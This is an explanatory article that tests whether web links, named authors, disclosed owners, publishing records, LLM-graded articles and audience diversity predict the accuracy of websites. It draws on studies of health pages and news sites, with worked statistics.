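C now counts as slightly reliable because A's recommendation outweighs B's. A's score has dropped slightly because B, an unreliable site, links to it, which seems unfair since A can't prevent that. A computer repeats the update until the scores stop changing, at about 0.88 for A, −0.95 for B and 0.07 for C.

If B sent all its links to C instead, the first update would give C a score of 0.3 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.06, and C would be classed as unreliable. C has two incoming links in both cases, so counting links wouldn't distinguish them.

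To see whether the results matched journalists' judgments, Burdisso and colleagues compared them with NewsGuard's scores for 85 sites. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the sites and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores.

| Method | Spearman correlation with NewsGuard |
|---|---|
| Plain PageRank | 0.54 |
| Spreading reliability, without the 85 sites' own labels | 0.67 |
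| Spreading reliability, with those labels | 0.80 |

The paper's headline figure is 0.80, but the program had been given labels for the sites it was tested on, which gave away part of the answer. The fair comparison is between 0.67 and 0.54. Knowing which sites link seems to help, though with only 85 sites, some of the gap could be due to chance.

Plain PageRank did better than its reputation might suggest, as heavily linked news sites tended to rank higher with NewsGuard. Its ordinary correlation with NewsGuard's scores was only 0.31, probably because that measure is sensitive to the enormous PageRank scores of a few giant sites. Size may explain part of the relationship, because big newsrooms attract links and can also afford the corrections pages and staff biographies that earn points from NewsGuard.

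The method was also much better at recognizing reliable sites than unreliable ones. In a test on 400 labelled sources, it misclassified none of the 294 reliable ones as unreliable, but it identified only 39% of the 106 unreliable or mixed ones. Burdisso and colleagues suggest this is because the method had few known unreliable sites to learn from. Another possible reason is that reliable sites link to unreliable ones without meaning to recommend them.

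### Links that aren't recommendations

People link to pages they disagree with. A fact-checker who debunks a false story will often link to it so that readers can see the original. None of these methods uses the sentence around the link, so the fact-checker's good reputation raises the score of the site she is criticizing.

Other links remain only because no one has removed them. One reply to *Breast cancer on the world wide web* described a Google search for the most commonly used search engines. The second result was a document that didn't mention Google, probably because its author had last updated it in 1996. People had linked to it years before and had no reason to remove the links. A medical page can likewise keep a high score after new research has made its advice outdated. According to the same correspondence, search engines also make well-linked pages easier to find, which brings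 them still more links. A new page therefore starts at a disadvantage, however good its content.

And some links are for sale. Site owners can pay for links, trade them, or create networks of sites that link to one another. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, looked for signs of this using data from Ahrefs, a company that sells link data to the SEO trade. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024) reports that Ahrefs's figures correlate strongly with PageRank, so they are a reasonable substitute for it. Carragher and colleagues had reliability labels for 3,211 news sites, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, and compared them with where each site's links came from:

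| Share of a site's incoming links that come from | Correlation with reliability |
|---|---|
| .edu sites, mostly American universities | 0.09 |
| .gov sites, belonging to American governments | 0.08 |
| Forums, comments and other users' posts | −0.10 |
| Blogs on the free host Blogspot | −0.25 |

Links from universities and governments hardly distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones. Links from free blogs are more informative, and they suggest that a site is unreliable. Carragher and colleagues take this as a sign that the links are manufactured, since anyone can set up a hundred free blogs to link to a site. That is plausible, but unreliable sites may also have sincere fans who write blogs.

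Their evidence on link schemes is harder to explain as people recommending things they have read. They found 270 sites that each linked to at least three known unreliable news sites and together sent such sites at least 400,000 links. They then used software to pick out likely unreliable news sites among the other sites these 270 linked to, and checked a sample of 200 by hand. Of the 200, 42% were not news sites, but 83% of those that were news sites were unreliable. A site can therefore have many links because it is part of a scheme.

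Carragher and colleagues' best model used Ahrefs's data on the sites that each news site linked to. It classified 84% of the news sites correctly, compared with 63% for calling every site reliable. The researchers suggest that outgoing links reveal more than incoming ones about a publisher's intentions because the publisher chooses them. By contrast, when Burdisso and colleagues scored sites by outgoing links alone, the correlation with NewsGuard's ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.30. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Carragher and colleagues used only the ten sites with the most links to or from each news site.

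They also dropped every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, mainly to remove dead sites, but this also excluded more than 500 working ones. Their results therefore apply to fairly well-linked news sites and can't show whether obscure ones are less reliable.

### Links across the whole web

The largest recent test is by Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*. They mapped more than a billion links among roughly 50 million domains for each of three months in late 2024, then trained models to predict Lin and colleagues' merged expert ratings, which run from 0 to 1. They tested the models on domains whose ratings the models hadn't seen. For the December data, the average errors were:

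| What the model used | Average error | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 | – |
| Simple features, such as the number of links in and out | 0.145 | 13% |
| The pattern of links around the site | 0.128 | 23% |
| The site's text | 0.118 | 29% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 34% |
| Links and text from more than one month | 0.107 | 36% |

Link counts predict a site's accuracy slightly better than nothing, and the neighborhood of linked sites around it predicts accuracy better than the counts do. Some of that gain may come from the more powerful model that Kondrup and colleagues used for neighborhoods, but a test within that model suggests that the neighborhood itself matters. With 30 neighbors sampled at each step, the model's error was 0.138 when it used only sites one link away and 0.129 when it used sites up to three links away, so including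 indirectly linked sites helped.

As in the depression study 20 years earlier, text did better than links, but this time adding links to the text improved the result a little. The link model's largest error was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the text model. Kondrup and colleagues think this may be because some sites have too few links to judge.

They also built a model like Carragher and colleagues', using only features they could calculate from public data. Its average error was 0.428, far worse than guessing. It may have done poorly because it lacked the commercial data it was designed for, but a method that fails this badly without one company's data isn't reliable for general use.

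All these errors measure distance from expert ratings, which include judgments about political bias and disclosure as well as accuracy. The choice between a link-based score and an expert rating can reverse a finding. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares the sources cited in Google's AI-written summaries with the ordinary results on the first page. The cited sources were slightly more credible by the merged expert ratings (by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1) but slightly less credible by Burdisso and colleagues' link-based scores (by 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1). Both differences are too small to matter to anyone reading the summaries.

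## Do named authors and disclosed owners mean more accurate pages?

Checklists for judging web pages usually start with who wrote the page and who owns the site. The JAMA benchmarks give a point for disclosing each, and NewsGuard gives 12.5 of its 100 points for disclosing owners and writers. Health research tests most directly whether pages with these disclosures are more accurate, because researchers can check a page about asthma, for example, against a clinical guideline. The studies that looked at authorship separately found little or no difference in accuracy between pages with and without a named author. Ownership is harder to test because few sites in these studies hid it.

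### Fever in children

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, studied 100 web pages about treating a child's fever at home, found through Yahoo, AltaVista and Google. They used authoritative medical sources to define what such a page should contain, and rated each page against that standard as "more accurate" or "less accurate". They then checked the pages for the features that published guidelines recommend.

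Accuracy was associated with the HONcode seal, an address ending in .org and a copyright notice. It was not associated with naming the author or with the author's having medical credentials. Advertising and a lack of recent dates, both supposed warning signs, were not associated with inaccuracy.

Fallis and Frické also counted incoming links, which aren't among the three features. Just under half of the sites had links from more than 1,000 others, and the most popular had about 37,000. In the later study of carpal tunnel sites, links did indicate accuracy. Frické and colleagues again found that medical credentials weren't an indicator, whether the author or the sponsor held them. An unbiased presentation was one, but a reader probably has to know a fair amount about carpal tunnel syndrome already to tell whether a page is unbiased.

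The same approach gave similar results outside medicine. Frické and Fallis (2004), in *Indicators of accuracy for answers to ready reference questions on the internet*, tested the usual signs on short factual questions that a librarian might answer from an almanac. Many of the signs, such as the absence of advertising, did not correlate with accuracy, but links again did.

The copyright notice is the most surprising of the three features that predicted accuracy in the fever test. Anyone can type one in a few seconds, so signalling theory gives no reason to expect it to predict accuracy. Perhaps, like the disclaimers on depression sites, it mainly indicated that an organization ran the page. The result may also have been luck, since a researcher who tests many features will usually find a few that seem to work. Testing the same features on other pages would help show whether it was.

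### Harmful advice about herbs

Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004) did this with herbal medicine in *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information*. In July 2003 they searched the ten most popular search engines for ginseng and cancer, ginkgo and memory loss, and St. John's wort and depression. They collected every first-page result, including paid links, and had 150 sites left after removing duplicates and sites with no relevant health information.

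Walji and colleagues started with 22 criteria, but in an earlier trial two people often disagreed about whether a site met them, even for criteria that seem factual. They wrote stricter definitions and kept the 15 criteria that people could apply consistently. One researcher then checked each site against those 15.

Two clinically trained reviewers looked for statements that could physically harm someone who followed them. These included recommendations to take too high a dose, advice to treat yourself instead of seeing a doctor, and suggestions to take St. John's wort with an antidepressant that interacts with it. The reviewers worked from copies without the site's name, logo or address. The researchers didn't try to measure accuracy, because they thought there was too little research on herbal medicine to establish what was accurate.

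They found harmful statements on 38 of the 150 sites, or 25%. The published counts show how often such statements appeared on sites with and without each feature:

| Feature | Harmful, among sites with it | Harmful, among sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | 11 of 41 (27%) | 27 of 109 (25%) |
| Author's credentials | 3 of 17 (18%) | 35 of 133 (26%) |
| Author's affiliation | 6 of 17 (35%) | 32 of 133 (24%) |
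| References | 14 of 54 (26%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Clear sources | 31 of 100 (31%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Editorial review | 5 of 9 (56%) | 33 of 141 (23%) |
| Copyright notice | 31 of 105 (30%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| Disclosed owner | 35 of 144 (24%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

None of the 15 criteria showed a significant association with harmful statements. Walji and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. They chose this threshold because they ran 44 tests, and at the more usual 5% about two of those would be significant by chance (44 × 0.05 = 2.2). Two criteria, clear sources and editorial review, were significant at 5%, but the sites that met them had more harmful statements than those that didn't.

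In the invented example of 1,000 pages, a missing author's name doubled the odds that a page was inaccurate. On the herbal sites it made no difference. The name was missing from 27 of the 38 harmful sites (71%) and from 82 of the other 112 (73%), so its absence multiplied the odds of harm by

0.71 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.97.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, so this result doesn't prove that authorship is useless. Harmful statements were 2 percentage points more common on sites with a named author, but the true difference could plausibly range from 14 points less common to 18 points more common. A study with these numbers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 1% significance threshold only if the difference is at least about 25 points, which would be surprising for a byline. For example, harmful statements would have to appear on 7% of sites with an author and 32% of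 those without.

The judgments of harm were also somewhat noisy. Two more reviewers, who didn't know what the study was testing, rated 30 of the sites as a check. The published agreement figures imply that each found harmful statements on three sites, with only one site in common. After they discussed their disagreements, their ratings matched the original pair's on 28 of the 30. Still, random mistakes about which sites are harmful will make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

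The features that predicted accuracy for fever pages did poorly here. Harmful statements were nearly twice as common on sites with a copyright notice as on sites without one, though this difference could be due to chance. Four of the 16 .org sites (25%) had harmful statements, the same rate as in the whole sample. The seven university and government sites had none, but if each had a 25% risk, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of the seven had harmful statements.

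Walji and colleagues mention earlier studies that linked accuracy to references, no financial interest, copyright notices and editorial policies, but they cite only one study for each feature. If any of these features had a strong and general effect, we would expect more studies to have found it.

### Errors on breast cancer pages

Elmer Bernstam, a Houston physician who had also worked on the herbal study, published a larger test with colleagues in 2008. They ran 15 searches about breast cancer on five search engines and collected 343 pages. They checked each page against 15 criteria, which included the author's credentials, references and an editorial review process, according to HealthDay. Two clinicians independently judged whether the pages were accurate.

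Bernstam and his colleagues found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 pages, or 5.2% of the pages they reviewed. No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified those pages. Bernstam said of disclosed credentials and affiliations, "But none of this ensures accuracy" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2008).

In the study, pages that met more criteria in total were slightly less likely to have errors. The correlation was −0.128. Squaring that gives 0.016, so the number of criteria met explained 1.6% of the variation in whether a page had errors.

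That makes the criteria sound more useless than they were. As in the invented example, the correlation is low partly because so few pages are bad. Dividing the correlation by √(0.052 × 0.948) shows how far apart the two groups were:

0.128 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 0.57.

Pages with errors therefore met fewer criteria than the others by a little over half a standard deviation, which many researchers would call a medium-sized difference. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen page with errors would meet fewer criteria than a randomly chosen error-free page about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score therefore helps a little, but if a reader rejected every page with a low score, most of those pages would have no errors.

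An earlier study by some of the same researchers has a reputation for reaching the opposite conclusion, but its result depends on very few sites. In a 2001 abstract, Meric and colleagues scored 184 breast cancer sites on authorship, references, dates and disclosure. They found inaccurate information on 10% of the sites that met fewer than three of these criteria and 2% of those that met three or more. Only about 12 sites were inaccurate, roughly ten in the low-scoring group and two in the high-scoring one. The difference was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047), and a different verdict on one or two sites would have changed that.

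Those numbers correspond to a correlation of about −0.15, nearly the same as the −0.128 in the later study, so the two studies hardly conflict. Readers came away with different impressions because the earlier study reported a fivefold difference in risk and the later one reported 1.6% of the variation. The comparison is rough, since one study used four criteria and the other 15, but together they suggest that sites that disclose more make slightly fewer errors.

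Meric and colleagues also found no inaccuracies on the 16 sites that met all four criteria. This could be due to chance, because if the 12 inaccurate sites had been scattered at random among the 184, a group of 16 would have included none of them about a third of the time.

Neither result shows that authorship itself matters. For instance, a site's total could be higher because a hospital runs it, while its accuracy could come from the hospital's doctors. The 2008 study also had only 18 inaccurate pages, so it had little chance of isolating the effect of one feature. If 27% of its pages named an author, as on the herbal sites, and authorship made no difference, about five of the 18 inaccurate pages would name one, though chance could easily make it two or nine. If a named author halved the odds of an error, the expected number would be about three, which is too close to five to tell apart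 in a sample this small.

A page's subject mattered far more than any disclosure. The odds of an inaccurate statement were 15.6 times as high on pages that discussed complementary or alternative medicine as on those that didn't. For example, if 2% of the pages without such material had errors, their odds of an error would be 2 to 98. Multiplying by 15.6 gives odds of about 31 to 98, or a 24% chance of an error, for pages that discussed these treatments.

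Part of this gap may exist because clinicians are quicker to mark an alternative treatment wrong, though they would often be right to do so. The topic also has an advantage as a warning sign because it is hard to hide. A clinic owner can quickly add his name and credentials to a page, but he can't use the page to sell a herbal cure for breast cancer without mentioning the cure.

### Studies that measured coverage

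Some studies cited on this question measure coverage more than correctness, including the one in which depression sites with health professionals scored higher.

In *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002) examined 121 sites on five subjects: chronic lung disease, sprained ankles, emergency contraception, heavy periods and female sterilisation. They recorded whether each site gave its sources, gave dates, and indicated how strong the evidence was for different claims. They measured accuracy as the share of statements in a published guideline that the site included.

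By this measure, 28 sites covered more than two thirds of the guideline, 43 covered between one and two thirds, and 50 covered less than a third. The three features correlated slightly, or at best moderately, with coverage. Kunst and colleagues concluded that apparently credible sites may not be more accurate, but their measure could put a short, correct page in the lowest group.

A more recent study of websites about statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, shows the difficulty even more clearly. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024) scored the accuracy of the top 20 sites in a Google search on 20 items, such as "lists the side effects" and "mentions that statins must not be used during pregnancy". Each site got two points for a complete answer, one for a partial answer and none for leaving the item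 out. The average score was 14.35 out of 40.

None of the 20 sites contradicted any item on the list. Even a *Telegraph* article headlined "Why I've ditched statins for good" didn't count as inaccurate. By the study's standard there were no errors to predict, so the scores reflect how thorough each site was.

Ling and colleagues also gave each site up to 13 points for credibility, one each for things like references, a postal address, the author's qualifications and disclosed funding. They found no significant correlation between credibility and accuracy. The scores they list for the 20 sites give a correlation of about 0.19, but with so few sites the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.59, a range that includes both no relationship and a strong one.

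Only eight of the sites gave the author's qualifications, and the study doesn't test that item separately. Some other items couldn't have helped predict accuracy. For example, every site got the point for having a privacy policy. Wikipedia, whose articles have no byline, got the highest accuracy score, 23.

The HONcode seal, which was associated with accuracy in the fever study, has a mixed record elsewhere. Statin sites with the seal averaged 16 points for accuracy and those without it averaged 13.25, but the difference could be due to chance. Among breast cancer sites, commercial ones had the most errors, yet Meric and colleagues found the seal on 25% of them, compared with 8% of professional sites and 5% of non-profit sites. None of the sites displaying the seal met all eight of its principles.

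### When nearly every site has the feature

A feature that almost every site has can't do much to separate good sites from bad ones. Of the 150 herbal sites, 144 disclosed their owner. Three of the six that didn't had harmful statements, compared with 24% of those that did, but one harmful site more or fewer among the six would change their 50% rate by 17 points. Even if all six had been among the 38 harmful sites, a reader who avoided them would still have encountered the other 32.

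The same thing happened in the study by Kunst and colleagues, where 113 of the 121 sites gave a source for their information, leaving only eight without one for comparison.

*How has the flu virus infected the Web?* compares 79 websites that were favorable or neutral towards flu vaccination with ten that opposed it. The owner's name appeared on 96% of the favorable or neutral sites and 80% of the opposing ones, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The owner's credentials or status appeared on 94% and 70%, respectively.

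Those percentages work out to five sites without a named owner, two of which opposed vaccination (40%), and 84 sites with one, eight of which opposed it (10%). Sites without a named owner were therefore about four times as likely to oppose vaccination, but eight of the ten opposing sites did name an owner. The study also compared sites by their stance on vaccination rather than the accuracy of their claims, and a site that favors vaccination can still exaggerate how well a vaccine works.

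If hardly any site has a feature, checking for it also doesn't help readers choose among the many sites that lack it. *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media* reports that 94 of 100 websites failed the JAMA benchmark for authorship and 96 failed the one for disclosure.

### Who the author or owner is

The checklists give a page the same point for any name, no matter whose it is. A reader can judge the page better by looking at who is named.

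Two studies of hand conditions sorted sites by the kind of author. *Evaluating the Source and Content of Internet Information Regarding DeQuervain's Tenosynovitis* covers 109 sites about a painful condition of the tendons near the thumb, and *An Evaluation of the Source and Content of Dupuytren's Disease Information* covers 84 about a condition that bends the fingers towards the palm. Both classified the content as conventional, unconventional, misleading or uninformative. Their results together are:

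| Author | Sites | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Academic institution or physician | 109 | 0 |
| Site that only advertises a product | 24 | 16 |
| Other commercial site | 42 | 1 |
| Other health-care provider | 8 | 1 |
| Member of the public | 3 | 0 |
| Unidentified | 7 | 0 |

None of the seven sites with an unidentified author was misleading, while 16 of the 18 misleading sites existed only to advertise a product. Readers would therefore have avoided more misleading sites by skipping advertisements than by skipping anonymous sites.

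This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the advertising category depends on the content as well as the author. A site that only promotes a splint can't be expected to give a balanced account of the treatments. Selling products also isn't always a bad sign. Among the herbal sites, harmful statements appeared on 14 of the 79 that sold products (18%) and 24 of the 71 that didn't (34%), although that difference didn't pass the study's threshold either. One possible reason is that companies selling herbs worry about getting sued.

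Some of the best-informed publishers don't name authors. *Quality of web-based information at the beginning of a global pandemic* gives JAMA scores for 76 websites with advice on COVID-19, 56 of which named no author. Government and health-service sites met a median of zero of the four benchmarks, newspaper sites met one and general information sites met three. Yet *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of other studies from the first year of the pandemic, lists government and health-care sites among the sources with few inaccurate statements and independent users among those with many.

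Each of these findings comes from only a few studies in the review, and those studies covered different websites from the ones with JAMA scores. But the pattern makes sense. A health ministry usually publishes advice in its own name after several people have worked on it, and its readers care more about the ministry than about which employee wrote the page. The ministry would lose points on a checklist that requires a personal byline.

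A low checklist score can even lead researchers to condemn information they have checked and found mostly sound. *Misinformation of COVID-19 on the Internet* (Cuan-Baltazar, Muñoz-Perez and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 pages that Google returned on February 6, 2020. Of these, 43 met none of the JAMA benchmarks and 11 met all four. The researchers also compared the main ideas of 36 pages with the medical literature and judged 15 pages true, 16 partly true and five false.

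They concluded that by that date "no quality information was available on the internet about COVID-19". Their own comparison with the literature doesn't support such a broad claim, since only five of the 36 pages were false in it. It would have been more useful to check whether the five false pages met fewer benchmarks than the 15 true ones.

### News sites with hidden owners

None of these health studies shows whether news sites that hide their owners or writers publish more falsehoods. News is harder to test because there is no standard reference, like a clinical guideline, to check it against, so fact-checkers have to investigate each claim separately.

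NewsGuard's analysts record separate results for false content, disclosed ownership and named writers. Anyone with those records could count the sites with each combination of results and make a table like the one for herbal medicine.

Such a table could still mislead, because the same analyst judges all the criteria. An analyst who has just discovered that a site hides its owner may look harder for false stories or judge them more severely. That would produce a correlation even if hidden owners had nothing to do with accuracy. A blind fact-check of randomly chosen claims would avoid this.

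The answer could also depend on who recorded the disclosures, since NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index disagreed about disclosures of ownership and financing on most of the Italian sites they both rated. They agreed far more often about named writers, although a site can invent a writer.

Hidden ownership seems most worrying when a political group pays for a site that looks like a town's newspaper and doesn't disclose it. A test of accuracy could miss most of the problem. Such a site could correctly report every unpaid tax bill and drunk-driving arrest among one party's candidates and never mention those of the other party. Each story would pass a fact-check, and the site might have a lower error rate than the underfunded local paper it imitates.

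A study of such sites would therefore need to measure both how often their claims are false and which stories they leave out, since a site could be accurate but select its stories very badly. It would compare the rate of false claims with that of ordinary local papers covering the same places. To estimate omissions, a researcher could list the main local events from court records and council minutes and check how many each site covered.

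Even if every story on the imaginary site were true, readers would still benefit from knowing who owns it. A reader who learned that one party's campaign was paying for the site would have good reason to look elsewhere for news about that party's candidates. Disclosure can therefore be worth having even where it predicts errors poorly.

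## Does a site's publishing record predict better than its outward features?

A site can be judged by checking what it has already published and trusting it more if most of that was true. This ought to predict accuracy better than links, bylines and disclosed owners, which are only indirect signs of it, but nobody can check the claims of millions of sites by hand.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to measure the accuracy of web sources by computer in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. This measure doesn't penalize a short page for what it leaves out, unlike the scoring of the depression websites, which gave a site one point for each guideline statement it agreed with.

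The method has four steps:

1. Sixteen programs read web pages and turn sentences into three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
2. A statistical model estimates whether each page really states each fact, since the programs misread pages far more often than pages get facts wrong.
3. The model estimates which facts are true and which sources are accurate. Each answer depends on the other, so it starts with a guess and alternates between them until the numbers settle.
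4. A source's score is the average probability that its facts are true. Facts that the programs may have misread count for less.

The second step matters because without it, the model would attribute the programs' mistakes to the pages. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five programs of varying quality extract Obama's nationality from eight pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, even though four of the pages list USA, two list Kenya and two give no nationality. Without this step, the model would treat the question as a tie.

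### One disputed fact

Suppose that sites A and B say a bridge opened in 1931 and site C says 1932, and that there are ten possible wrong answers. Each site's vote is

10 × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

and votes for the same answer multiply. A year that no site gives gets 1. The probability of each year is its total divided by the sum of the totals for all 11 years.

Every site starts with an assumed accuracy of 0.8, so each vote is worth 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. That gives 1931 a score of 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 40 for 1932 and 9 for the other nine years together. The probability of 1931 is 1,600 ÷ 1,649, or 97%.

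Next, the model factors in the three sites' other claims. Suppose each site makes 100 claims, and other sites often contradict A and B but rarely contradict C. The average probability that a site's claims are true might then be 0.5 for A and B and 0.95 for C. A vote from A or B is now worth 10, and a vote from C is worth 190. The combined vote for 1931 falls to 10 × 10 = 100, which is less than 190, so C wins.

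| Answer | Sites | Probability at first | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | A and B | 97% | 33% |
| 1932 | C | 2% | 64% |
| Any other year | None | 1% | 3% |

This calculation assumes that the sites reached their answers independently. If B had copied A, only one of their votes should count, and the probability of 1932 would be 190 ÷ (190 + 10 + 9), or 91%. Dong and colleagues didn't correct for copying, because the methods for detecting it didn't yet work on billions of pages.

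### How the scores compared with PageRank

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and had enough data to score 5.6 million websites. Among 2,000 websites chosen at random, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

Random numbers would also be unrelated to PageRank, so the researchers' manual check is more important evidence. They examined ten facts from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the other 15 sites failed because of factual errors, and most failed because their facts were trivial (for example, that the films on a Hindi movie site are in Hindi).

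This is good evidence that obscure sites can be accurate, but weaker evidence that the score picks out the accurate ones, because the researchers didn't check a matching sample of low-scoring sites. More than half of the websites scored above 0.8, and perhaps most sites get birthplaces and release dates right. The extraction programs collect the kind of facts a database holds, such as dates of birth, so the score doesn't measure whether an article on back pain gives sensible advice.

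### Grading a site by its articles

Language models can judge whole articles, so they can cover much more of what a site publishes. In July 2026, Eldifrawi and colleagues reported the results of their system, which grades a domain without seeing its name. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains, 100 for each of Media Bias/Fact Check's low, medium and high credibility ratings. Llama 3.3 judged every article on four questions:

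- Does it agree with evidence from a Google search fully, partly or not at all?
- Does it use propaganda techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear?
- Is it politically biased?
- Does the headline misrepresent the article?

The system then calculates the share of a domain's articles that got each verdict, giving recent articles more weight. A decision tree, which sorts domains by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about these shares, predicts the credibility rating. The researchers also gave the tree a link-based rank and a score for page design, and measured how much each feature contributed to its decisions:

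| Feature | Weight in the tree |
|---|---|
| Factual articles | 0.568 |
| Articles without propaganda | 0.294 |
| Misleading articles | 0.052 |
| Biased articles | 0.043 |
| Deceptive headlines | 0.013 |
| Four other article features | 0.026 |
| Link-based rank | 0.004 |
| Page design | 0.000 |

The tree got 88% of the ratings right, compared with a third for guessing. When old articles counted as much as new ones, it got 83% right.

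### How much of that result is built in

Links and design have low weights, but a decision tree can give an informative feature a low weight if it has already used another feature with the same information. For example, the share of articles with propaganda is 1 minus the share without it, yet one has a weight of 0.294 and the other 0.006. Removing the weak features is a better test. Accuracy stayed at 88% with only the top five features, so the link rank added nothing to the information already available from the articles.

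The link rank was also very crude, with only four letter grades (A+, A, A− and B+). Burdisso and colleagues got much more information from links by tracking which sites linked to which.

The larger problem is that the benchmark, Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating, already includes points for factual reporting and political moderation, so factual articles and political bias are likely to predict it. The rating also includes points for traffic, which probably correlates with links, but the link rank still didn't help predict it.

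The model's check of the facts is also not fully independent of links, because its evidence comes from Google's search results, which Google ranks partly by links. Link authority therefore has some influence on which articles the system counts as factual. Eldifrawi and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with those of three graduate students on 100 articles and found a correlation of 0.89 for factuality. But the students worked from evidence supplied to them, so this shows that the model compares an article with evidence much as a person would. If the evidence was wrong, the model and the students would have made the same mistake.

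A fairer test would grade each site on the articles it published in one month, then see whether that grade predicted the errors found in a blind fact-check of the next month's claims better than links or disclosure did. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Eldifrawi and colleagues did this. The record would probably predict errors better, since careless newsrooms tend to stay careless, but by how much is unknown.

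### When the record is one article long

The mistakes in Eldifrawi and colleagues' study show that a publishing record can mislead when it contains few articles. In one test run, the tree misclassified 11 of 91 domains. It rated Fox News high in credibility, although Media Bias/Fact Check rated it low, because the dataset contained only one Fox News article, which was factual and neutral.

Giving more weight to recent articles can let one article dominate a short record. An article's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of years between it and the site's newest article). The site act.tv had one article from 2025, with a weight of 1, and four from 2016, with a weight of 0.1 each. The 2025 article therefore had 71% of the total weight (1 ÷ 1.4). Llama wrongly judged it factual, and the site's predicted rating rose from medium to high.

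The system made no mistakes on domains with eight or more articles, and the researchers recommend using more than eight. That may be enough articles to reproduce a three-level rating, but it is far too few to measure an error rate. Media Bias/Fact Check's minimum of five stories is also far too few for that.

### Signs inside the article

If checking the facts is too slow, one can look for features of the writing that tend to accompany errors. Srba and colleagues describe this as a two-step approach: a program detects many small signals, then combines them into a judgment of credibility. They think it could be more accurate and easier to explain than having a program directly classify an article as fake or real.

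Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, tested 16 such indicators on 40 widely shared articles about public health and climate science. Six people with training in journalism or reasoning, but no expertise in either subject, recorded the indicators. Half of the indicators came from the title and text, such as tone and logical fallacies, and the other half required looking elsewhere, such as at the advertising or the sources an article cited. The researchers compared the results with credibility ratings from experts in the two fields.

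Articles that represented their sources fairly got higher ratings from the experts, and clickbait titles and exaggerated or emotional language went with lower ones. The verdicts of established fact-checkers also matched the experts' ratings. The number of ads was not significantly correlated with the ratings, but ads that the annotators considered aggressively placed seemed to go with lower ratings. With 40 articles, a correlation has to be about 0.31 or larger to be statistically significant, so the number of ads could still be weakly related to credibility.

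Zhang and colleagues left out all information about publishers and authors, so their study can't show whether the text predicts better than a byline. They also didn't test how easy the indicators are to fake. Sandro Hawke, a co-author, pointed this out at a 2018 meeting, according to minutes from the web standards body W3C (2018). Removing a clickbait title takes a hoaxer seconds, while representing sources fairly is hard if they contradict the story.

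Recording the indicators took the annotators hours, and one called the work tedious. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do it instead. Three experts and the model answered the same questions about 352 Italian news articles, based on six criteria that mostly came from the Global Disinformation Index. The model agreed well with the experts on what type of news the article was, whether it opened with a factual summary, and whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language. The weaker agreement on sensational language matters because emotional language was among the indicators that tracked expert ratings in the 2018 study. Nobody has shown that an article with a factual opening is more likely to be true.

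### Who reads the site

A site's audience may also give some indication of its quality. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and NewsGuard's scores for 3,765 domains. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The paper measured the political diversity of a site's audience by the variance of its visitors' positions, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Three visitors at 1, 4 and 7 give a variance of 6, while three at 6, 7 and 7 give about 0.2.

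Popularity hardly predicted NewsGuard's scores, with correlations of 0.03 for the number of visitors and 0.05 for page views. The political diversity of a site's audience did better, at 0.38 among sites with the same average partisanship, or 0.22 when frequent visitors counted for more. An earlier version, *Political audience diversity and news quality* by Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues, gave correlations of 0.32 and 0.14 without the adjustment for average partisanship.

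The link between audience diversity and NewsGuard scores came mostly from sites whose average visitor was a Republican. Among those sites, one standard deviation more diversity was associated with about 13 more NewsGuard points. Among sites with mostly Democratic visitors, it was associated with about three more points, and with less than one when frequent visitors counted for more. So, at least in those years, a narrow audience was a much better warning sign for sites with Republican audiences than for sites with Democratic ones.

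Part of the correlation may also be unrelated to accuracy. A site that mixes opinion into its news loses NewsGuard points and probably puts off readers from the other party, even if all its facts are right.

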